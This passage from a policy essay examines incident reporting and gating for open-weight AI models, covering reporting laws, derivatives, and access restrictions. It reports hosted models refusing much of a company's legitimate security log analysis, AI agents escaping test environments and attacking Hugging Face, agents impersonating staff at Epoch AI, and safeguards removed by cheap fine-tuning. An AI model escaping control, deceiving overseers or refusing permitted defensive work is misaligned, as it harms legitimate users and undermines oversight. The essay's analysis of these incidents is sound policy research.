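For those models, the obvious place to report a problem is the discussion page on Hugging Face. A comment there is attached to the right derivative, and other users can see it and add their own examples. But attackers can see it immediately too, it has no standard format, and it may go unread if the uploader no longer maintains the model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom studied users' comments on Hugging Face systematically. There is therefore little evidence about how often people use them to report faults or whether anyone responds.

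Public databases are better for learning from past events. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026, though this is an entry number, not an exact count. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports and notes that the number of AI incidents in it rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

This growth is hard to interpret because it also depends on what journalists cover and what editors add. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Some came from editors working through older stories, and a cluster came from Kosovo because the editors had collected reporting from there. Incidents also vary in size, and a single entry covers a Taiwanese gang that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

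The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 items in early December 2026, more than ten times as many. It collects news stories automatically, uses AI to label them, and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. Recent items include a lawsuit over training data and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. Such items are reasonable for a news monitor, but a developer trying to learn how its open model fails would have to search through a lot of unrelated material.

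### Finding and repairing the faulty copy

A report can help fix a model only if someone can identify the model, and victims often can't. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, attempted to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name the models in its public account because it had not verified which ones were involved. Epoch at least knew who had run the agents, while the victim of an anonymous scam may have only a recording or an email.

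Even when the victim knows which model was involved, the report may go to someone who can't repair it. The original developer can't change the files that the prescription supplier uploaded or the copies that hospitals already run, but it can correct its own version, warn the supplier, and ask the hosting platform to post a notice. If the supplier has gone out of business, the hospitals may have to find another company to repair the model or stop using it.

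*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that distilbert-student, a small language model with a security vulnerability, had been fine-tuned into 24 other models. Only four of these had moved to safetensors, a file format designed to prevent hidden code from running when the weights are loaded. The rest kept the older .bin format. The vulnerable model was also used in 82 apps on Hugging Face and in a plug-in for an automation program, whose makers packaged the code for others to install. Security warnings stayed with the original model, so someone who installed the automation program would have had little chance of seeing them.

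Popular models have many derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled descendants of four small language models. It proposes a safety patch that people can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. This would be much easier than correcting thousands of models one by one, but somebody still has to apply the patch to each copy.

A hosting platform could automatically post a warning on the page of every declared derivative and email its maker. Lineage tests could find some undeclared derivatives. The platform could also email users who had downloaded the model while logged in, as a developer can email those on the list from a gated download. None of this would reach people who got the files elsewhere and run them offline.

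Some users would ignore a repair even if they heard about it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that people install ordinary security updates because the updates protect them, and each update also leaves attackers with one fewer target. But someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses, because the malware harms other people. Those people are no safer when honest users install the new version.

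This is a strong objection to relying on repairs to prevent deliberate misuse, but it applies much less to faults that hurt the user. A hospital wants its prescriptions to be right, so it has good reason to install a correction. So does a company whose AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

The kind of flaw should therefore affect when researchers publish the details. If attackers could use a flaw against people who run the model, publishing after 90 days may expose everyone whose derivative hasn't been fixed. A longer delay could be sensible if makers of derivatives are working on a fix. If the flaw is a new way to get around a model's refusals, waiting for users to update achieves little, because the people most likely to misuse the model will keep the old version. Publishing early would help companies that host the model add filters.

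Repairs may also be incomplete. *Can Open Be Too Open?* argues that only retraining a model from scratch can guarantee that a vulnerability is gone, and retraining is usually too expensive to repeat after every discovery. A separate program that checks the units in each summary against those in the prescription might protect hospitals sooner than new weights would.

### Ten reports from a thousand incidents

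Even a well-designed channel will receive reports of only some of the harm. Suppose an open model is involved in 1,000 incidents in a year. The shares below are illustrative.

| Step | Share that continues | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| An incident occurs | | 1,000 |
| Somebody notices it | Half | 500 |
| Somebody traces it to the model | A fifth | 100 |
| Somebody reports it | A tenth | 10 |

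The developer sees the ten reports but doesn't know any of the shares. If each share could be anywhere from half to double its value in the table, ten reports could result from anywhere between 125 and 8,000 incidents. A rise to 20 reports the following year might mean that harm had doubled, or that a newspaper had told people where to send complaints.

To calculate a rate of harm, the developer would need to know both the true number of incidents and how much people used the model. A thousand incidents would be a rate of one in 1,000 over a million uses, but one in a million over a billion uses. The developer cannot work out the number of uses from download counts.

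A few good reports can still reveal a shared flaw, even if they don't measure how common it is. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 incidents have the same cause, and that each independently has a 1% chance of leading to a report, as in the table. The developer then has an 87% chance of receiving at least one report about the flaw and a 60% chance of receiving at least two.

Two reports could be enough if they contain the right details. If two hospitals using different derivatives of the same model both report that micrograms were changed to milligrams, the developer has good reason to test the original model. The developer could reproduce the error the same day and warn the makers of other derivatives without knowing how many patients had received a wrong dose. The two FDA reports about missing emergency alerts were useful for the same reason.

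A rarer flaw that causes only 20 of the 1,000 incidents has an 18% chance of producing at least one report. The calculation also overstates the chance of a report for harm that people seldom notice, such as code with subtle security weaknesses, and for misuse by someone who hides the model's role. Developers and outside researchers have to look for those problems by testing the weights directly.

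## Legal duties to report incidents and how they fit open models

Most reports about open models are voluntary, but California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents. None of these laws exempts a model from incident reporting just for having public weights. However, the duty falls mainly on the company that trained the original model, which usually knows the least about what happened.

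The EU's AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, adds specific deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
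| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Same | Much the same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same | Much the same | "Serious incidents", including serious harm to one person's health |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
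| If danger is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency management agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law, with yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | Same, with summaries from 2028 | Confidential channels for employees who raise concerns | Authorities must protect confidential information |
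| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the law's deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its penalties.

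### What the American laws require for open weights

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words.

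Both laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
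- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The first and last categories, unauthorised access and a model evading its developer's monitoring, fit open weights badly. A developer that publishes a model under the MIT licence has authorised everyone to copy and change it, so there is seldom any unauthorised access to report. When the model runs on somebody else's computer, the developer has no monitoring for the model to evade. The remaining categories are catastrophes and loss of control, and neither law defines "loss of control".

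The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes many open models. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion weights per token, so it would need about 3,300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Developers who disclose their training set sizes usually give figures in the tens of trillions. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer because of its larger models, but it has to report only incidents involving its frontier models. California encourages but does not require reports about other models.

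Both states require incident reports from every frontier developer, meaning any developer above the computing threshold. The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A well-funded start-up below that revenue that published a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

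The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so one that first learns of an injury from a newspaper eight months later can still file on time. Neither law requires developers to look for incidents among downloaded copies, and a developer that avoids learning about them has less to report. The laws do require developers to give the public a way to contact them, and developers may learn of incidents that way.

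It is unclear whether a modified copy still counts as one of the original developer's models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, accompanied by a memo on agreed changes. According to the memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". This implies that developers might have to report on modified copies. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) interprets the provision as letting companies separate what they controlled from what others did.

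The bill that replaced the first version does not contain that sentence. The new text says only that a large developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. A cautious developer would probably report a serious incident involving a derivative and explain what it did not know, but one that stayed silent would have an arguable defence.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

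The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" fairly strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it adds restrictions once a company has a certain number of users. Proportionate safety restrictions may be acceptable. The licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be a difficult case, because its security review is a safety measure but applies only to hosts with very high revenue.

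A provider loses the exemption if its model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, although the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

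The exemption therefore makes no difference to incident reporting. Providers of general-purpose models have this duty only if the model has systemic risk, whether it is open or closed. The compute threshold matters more. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American states'. Meta released the model before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

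The EU's definition of a serious incident is also much broader. It includes serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and any death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, which can include the hospitalization of one person.

The Code of Practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also look for incidents, for example by considering news stories, research papers and incident databases, and by telling downstream companies and users where to send reports. This duty to look suits open models better than the American approach, because it doesn't depend on the developer having logs. Companies that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025,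 must still report serious incidents under the EU AI Act, but without the Code's fixed deadlines.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A modifier who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must report incidents involving the new version.

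Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to meeting the test. If a small firm trains an existing model for a week on eight processors, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it uses about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the firm would need to do more than 30,000 times as much training to become a provider. Yet Casper and colleagues found that removing a model's safeguards may take only minutes, so the test is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

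The American laws lead to a similar result for a different reason. Computation from the original training and any later fine-tuning counts toward the total that makes a model a frontier model, so the small firm's version could qualify. But a person is a frontier developer only if that person "used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and on the most natural reading, the firm did not.

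The first version of New York's law also covered companies that spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The replacement has no such clause.

The EU has a separate rule for complete AI systems. A company that builds a model into a product for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, is the provider of that system, however little training it did. It must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The duty makes more sense here because the company chose the use and has a relationship with the customer. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

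### China's binding rules and its advice

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, binding since November 2025, cover anyone who runs a network or provides services over one in mainland China. Most operators must report a large enough incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A company hosting an open model would have to report a large breach of its servers, but not a case of the model giving someone dangerous advice, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

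China's interim measures on generative AI, binding since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. If a company discovers illegal content or a user breaking the law, it must act and report to the authorities. This duty again falls on the model's host. A developer that only publishes weights is probably not covered, since the measures exclude those who develop the technology without offering it as a service to the public.

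TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, has also published a safety framework, which is advisory and carries no penalty for ignoring it. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends that developers of open-source models work more closely with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. This could encourage developers to agree on who should report faults to whom.

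### One injury and three companies

Suppose a large developer publishes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to cross every threshold. A small firm fine-tunes it for a week to make a home-repair assistant, and a third company hosts the result. The assistant tells a user to mix two cleaning products, the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and the user spends a week in hospital with damaged lungs.

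| Company | What it knows | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Nothing, unless somebody tells it | No duty to report | Must report once it learns that its model was involved |
| Small firm | How it changed the model, and any complaint from the user | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Hosting company | The prompts, the answers and the customer's account | No duty to report | No duty to report |

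In the three American states, nobody has to report this incident, because only one person was hurt and bad advice is probably not a loss of control. The original developer might have to report if the assistant could also operate the user's boiler, ignored an instruction to turn it off, and burned the user. A single injury is enough for the loss-of-control category, but the duty would also depend on whether a derivative counts as the original developer's model.

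In the EU, a serious injury to one person is enough to trigger the duty to report. The small firm has done far too little fine-tuning to become the model's provider, and home-repair advice is not a high-risk use, so the duty stays with the original developer if it learns of the injury. The duty applies even if the developer's model was only an indirect cause, although the developer could argue that the fine-tuning was to blame.

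No single company knows enough to explain what went wrong. The host has the conversation but may not know that anyone was hurt. The small firm can check whether its fine-tuning caused the error, but needs the prompt from the host. The original developer could test whether other derivatives make the same mistake, but only after it receives the prompt and learns of the injury.

The original developer might well never hear of the incident. The user would most likely complain to whoever's name is on the app. Neither the state laws nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require the small firm or the host to pass the complaint on. The developer would have to learn of it from a helpful employee at one of those companies, a news story, a lawsuit, or a user who worked out which model the app used and found the right contact address.

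The user could also report the injury to the authorities. California and New York both accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but this injury would probably not qualify as one. Their offices must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public.

### Filings and enforcement up to December 2026

California's reporting system is running. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office, directs developers and the public to a confidential portal. As of early December 2026, no incident report filed under the law is public, nor is any penalty for failing to file one. The law keeps reports confidential, so the office may have received some. It must produce its first summary from January 2027, but the summary will be anonymised and need not reveal whether any incident involved open weights.

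New York's law has not taken effect, and the state is still preparing to enforce it. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September. In November the office opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to register. Illinois's law has not taken effect either.

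The EU has not published any serious-incident reports under its rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. One of those cases was the July attack on Hugging Face. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI could investigate using its own records, which it could not have done if the agents had been running on a stranger's computer.

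Narayan suggests that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help when the developer, the small firm and the host are in different states, but only after someone has filed a report.

### Whether to widen the duties

The best argument for wider duties is that the present ones do not cover the companies with the most information. A host can see a harmful conversation, and a firm that sells an app hears from its customers, but neither has to tell the original developer. The thresholds also depend on how much computation a developer used, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

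According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's first version would also have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. A rule like this could help with open models, because a warning is more useful before people install a model than after thousands have copied it.

The opposing argument is that most people who modify models cannot comply. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model has no lawyer, no logs and no way to find out who was hurt. The student might reasonably stop publishing if faced with a 72-hour deadline and a possible fine. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

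Regulators would also struggle with the volume of reports. Hugging Face has more than three million public models. If one in a hundred led to a single report each year, an authority would receive 30,000 reports, or about 120 every working day. Many would probably describe ordinary mistakes, and staff could overlook the few that revealed a serious flaw.

A narrower change seems better than extending the existing duties to everyone. The law could require companies that host models for paying customers to tell the modifier and the original developer when they learn that a model may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The EU already has a similar rule requiring business users of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. Hosts have the records and usually the staff to do this, and hobbyists would have no new duties. The small firm in the example would hear about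 the poisoning from its host and could correct the model, but reports of injuries caused by privately run copies would still depend on the victims.

Lawmakers could make this change fairly soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, taking into account the views of the open-source community and others. New York's office can already consider additional reporting requirements.

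Some of the other proposals would be much harder for developers of open models to comply with. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second bill that would require independent audits and might limit the computing power available to AI companies. Hochul has also said that the state could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. A hosted service could comply by shutting down its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not shut down the copies other people had downloaded. Unless lawmakers made an exception, a kill-switch requirement would in practice stop developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered.

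## What gating takes away from openness

Gating reduces openness less than a kill-switch requirement, which would stop developers from publishing some models. A developer that gates a model still releases the weights, but it records, and sometimes chooses, who gets them from its page. Developers often still call gated models open, although some gates conflict with the usual definition of open source.

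### Which gates break the open-source rules

That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The non-profit lists ten rules, four of which matter for gates:

- Rule 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group.
- Rule 6 forbids restrictions on what people use the software for, such as business or genetic research.
- Rule 7 gives everyone who receives a copy the same rights, without a further agreement.
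- Rule 10 forbids licence terms that depend on a particular technology, such as a box users must click.

These rules concern the terms on which people hold a copy, and don't clearly stop a developer from choosing who receives one. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI seems to go further. Version 1.0 requires developers to make a system available "under terms and in a way" that lets people use it for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". The words "in a way" suggest that the method of distribution matters as well as the licence.

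| Restriction | In the licence | Only on the developer's download page |
|---|---|---|
| Login or click-through | Breaks rule 10, and rule 7 if each new recipient must agree again | Probably compatible if approval is automatic |
| Purpose test | Breaks rule 6 | The licence may pass, but users must ask for permission |
| Nationality bar | Breaks rule 5 | The licence may pass, but some people cannot get permission |

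A login is the mildest of the three. Someone who clicks through the gate on Apertus 1.5 can give the files to a friend under Apache 2.0, and the friend has the same rights without ever seeing the gate. A licence that made every later host show the same click-through box would break rule 10. That rule was written with CD-ROMs and mirror sites in mind, which can't show a pop-up, and a torrent of model weights can't show one either.

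Restricting access by purpose is harder to reconcile with openness, which includes the freedom to use a model for any purpose. The pathology model Prov-GigaPath has an open-source licence, but its access form limits users to research. It could pass the rules for open-source software if judged by its licence alone, but a company that wants to use it commercially cannot get it from the developer.

On nationality, the rules allow a licence to warn users that export laws apply to them, but not to include those laws' restrictions in its own terms. This was once disputed. A writer in Linux Today objected to an Apple licence, arguing that a discriminatory term is still discriminatory when a government is behind it. Meta's licence for its SAM image models would break the rules in two ways even if Meta removed the gate, because it excludes anyone targeted by trade controls and forbids military uses.

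An open-weight model with no gate and a permissive licence can still fall short of open source. The AI definition requires developers to publish their training code and to describe their data in enough detail that an expert could make a roughly equivalent model. When volunteers tested a draft, OLMo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Mixtral's weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, so it presumably failed because the required code or data information was missing. BLOOM would probably have passed with different licence terms. The organisation calls these results a learning exercise rather than certification. It reviews only legal documents, so it is unlikely to rule on an access form.

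The definition has no exception for dangerous uses. Stack Overflow (2022) quotes the organisation's defence of this: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." The article also gives a practical reason. If one developer forbade use in war and another forbade use in meat production, somebody who combined many components would struggle to obey all the bans. That is a good argument for common licence terms, but it doesn't show that the most dangerous models should be open source, because a developer can withhold such a model and not call it open source.

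### What waiting and rejected users lose

SAM 3 shows the practical drawbacks of a selective gate. The model finds, outlines and tracks objects in images and video, using a short text description or an example. The code is public, but under the instructions in Meta's *SAM 3*, users must request the weights and log in to download them once Meta has accepted the request. The form in Meta's *sam3* model card has fields for name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and records the user's location from their IP address, but has no field for what the applicant wants to do.

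Hugging Face's list of discussions about SAM 3 in March 2026 shows more than 40 threads, about a third of which concern getting access. Several later posts describe rejections:

- A student wanted to pick out buildings in drone images, and was shown no reason for the refusal.
- Another student was working on CT scans and could not continue training or testing a model without the SAM 3 weights.
- A developer in China wanted to make 3D characters and props, and also received no reason.
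- One applicant could not tell which part of the request had caused the rejection and offered to supply anything missing.
- Another had no memory of applying at all, yet the account showed a rejection.

Since rejected users can't apply again, a mistaken click could shut someone out until Meta resets the request. Hugging Face is unlikely to help because it does not normally intervene in a developer's decisions, according to a reply in the thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*.

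Some users suspect that nationality decides the outcome. In one thread title on the March list, a user writes in Chinese that Meta rejects Chinese users. In another, which drew 27 thumbs-up, a user claims to have got instant approval after changing their affiliation to an American university. Several of the rejected applicants were in China, and the trade-control term in Meta's licence might give it a legal reason for some refusals. But these posts can't establish a pattern, because approved applicants have little reason to write. A doctoral student who described their university as an Ivy League school was also asking for approval, which doesn't fit a simple rule based on country. The posts do show that applicants are left guessing. A short reason such as "incomplete form" or "legal restriction" would end much of the speculation, though it would also show dishonest applicants what to change.

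Even users who get approval lose time. The Bede Container Docs' *Using Models from MetaAi*, a guide to scientific computing, sends users to two separate forms for Meta's models of atoms and materials, then tells them to wait for a review. A University of Virginia course guide has students create an account, verify an email address, generate a token and accept a licence before they can download Llama. These steps may take one student ten minutes, but a class cannot start the exercise together if anyone's approval is late.

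Gates also hinder software that runs unattended. In the thread *SAM3 model in Microsoft Azure*, somebody helping a user run the model on Microsoft's cloud lists eight things to check first, including whether the server may read the stored token and whether Meta has approved the account behind it. Many projects also automatically test every proposed change on a fresh machine, and any test that uses a gated model needs an approved person's token to download it. Without one, the test fails. A public project can store the token as a secret on GitHub, but GitHub normally withholds secrets when testing changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the project, so outside contributors may be unable to run all the tests.

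### Harder replication and one company's choice

A rejected access request can block work on an open system that depends on the gated model. One applicant for Meta's SAM 3 was trying to reproduce CaP-X, an open-source robot control system that uses SAM 3 to recognise objects. Researchers whom Meta refuses can read the CaP-X code but can't run the full system as published.

An experiment is harder to repeat when it depends on several gated models. Suppose it uses models from three developers, and each approves 90% of legitimate applicants. If the developers decide independently, about 73% of these applicants will get access to all three models. If the developers all reject the same people, 90% can repeat the experiment, but the other 10% may be shut out of every experiment of this kind. The figures are illustrative, but developers seem more likely to reject the same people if they apply the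 same trade rules.

A researcher who is denied access to a model can sometimes find a copy elsewhere. For example, an account other than Meta's hosts *sam3-8bit*, a compressed conversion of SAM 3 whose maker summarises Meta's licence as allowing redistribution. This copy may be enough for someone who just wants to outline objects in photographs. It is less suitable for replication, because compression can change a model's results and this version is for Apple's MLX software.

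Open weights can also preserve the exact model that a study used. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which has made research harder to repeat. Gating doesn't harm researchers who already have the weights, but newcomers depend on the developer still reviewing requests years later. A company that has lost interest in an old model might leave those requests unanswered.

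Gating also lets a developer choose who examines its model. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let outside researchers, auditors and journalists find faults the developer missed, and let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave. A company that approves each request can quietly refuse its critics. Meta's SAM 3 form lists "Reporter" as a job title. Nothing suggests that Meta uses this to keep journalists out, but an applicant who receives no explanation cannot check. Solaiman sees a tension between reducing risks and concentrating power in the choice of release method, and unexplained decisions make that concentration harder to defend.

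### When a provider withdraws or refuses

Someone who gets access to a gated model needs the developer's agreement only once, while users of hosted models need it every day. Two events in 2026 showed how much can depend on that continuing agreement.

The first was the US export order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that barred even the company's own foreign employees from access and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

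Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its complaint about the procedure is more persuasive. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair rules for doing so. On 30 June, the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers had been without the affected models for more than two weeks, although Anthropic's other models still worked.

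If Fable had been an open-weight model, people who had downloaded it could have kept using it. This is a large advantage for a business or laboratory that cannot tolerate an interruption. It also worries governments, because nobody could have withdrawn the copies if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared. With a gated download, customers who had applied early would have kept the model, while those still waiting would have got nothing. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* mentions reports that government pressure on hosted models is pushing some developers towards open weights, because nobody can order a provider to switch those off.

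In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems because providers' safeguards hindered its use of hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events that contained real attack commands, and the safeguards on the hosted models they tried first could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. With GLM-5.2 running on their own machines, the staff did in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

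Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had acknowledged in its June statement that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

GLM-5.2 has no gate that could have delayed the responders. If Z.ai had reviewed each request by hand, Hugging Face would have needed to apply before it knew about the attack to have the model in time. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

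OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposes a compromise. If the provider had been able to verify that the log came from Hugging Face's own systems and that an authorised security team was asking, it could have relaxed its safeguards for that task alone and helped. OpenMined is promoting its own technology, but its diagnosis seems right. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet defenders for a similar purpose. An attack victim without approval would still lose time, since even Anthropic's fastest tier aims for a decision within two days.

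Many victims could not have followed Hugging Face's example anyway. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible, which also takes money, equipment and skill. It estimates that the processors needed to run even a reduced-precision version of the largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least about $200,000, not including servers. A small company under attack might get more from a hosted model with a quick exception than from a free download. Gating matters more for small models. In one thread on the SAM 3 list, a user asks for help with a laptop that has four gigabytes of graphics memory. For such users, approval may be the main barrier.

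### Whether restrictions reduce risk or move it

These losses might be justified if restrictions made everyone much safer. But Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions may instead push people into places where nobody monitors them.

Gomes's argument starts from inequality in computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so downloading one is their most practical way to get a model they control. If they lose that option and get no supervised alternative, Gomes expects some people to use unofficial channels, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do, without a matching fall in risk.

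Gomes supports this with two examples. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both examples show that bans don't end demand, but they don't measure what happens when a developer gates a model's weights. The survey was about public AI services, and the 69% includes leaders who only suspected use. It also doesn't show how many employees would have used the tools without a ban, so the bans may have reduced use considerably.

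Forum users send rejected applicants to ungated copies, which is more direct evidence of displacement. The original developer loses its record of those applicants, but it would not have known how they used the model even if it had approved them, so it loses less visibility than when someone leaves a monitored service.

Gomes also argues that withholding weights doesn't address the real weakness. Researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. This shows that hosting alone doesn't protect a model. But a host can inspect the training examples, close the account or withdraw the fine-tuning service, and a developer can't do any of this once someone has downloaded a copy.

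The paper doesn't recommend releasing everything without controls. Gomes would prefer to build checks into the processors that run the models, and accepts that restrictions work better alongside alternatives such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. Even then, people determined to avoid oversight would go elsewhere.

A related objection, based on Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk, is that a gate can prevent only the harm that the model would add to what people can already do. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and the gate deters 60 of them. The gate prevents 60 attempts if no other model would serve their purpose, but only three if 57 of the 60 switch to an equally capable ungated model.

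If an ungated model can do the same job, criminals can switch to it, which removes most of the gate's benefit. Switching also reduces the gate's burden on legitimate users, but usually by less, because some of them need a particular model. A researcher repeating a study, for example, needs the model that the study used.

Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so the limited evidence of it they found in early 2024 is no reason to assume that today's models add little risk. Developers need to reassess marginal risk for each release.

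### The case for barriers that some people can evade

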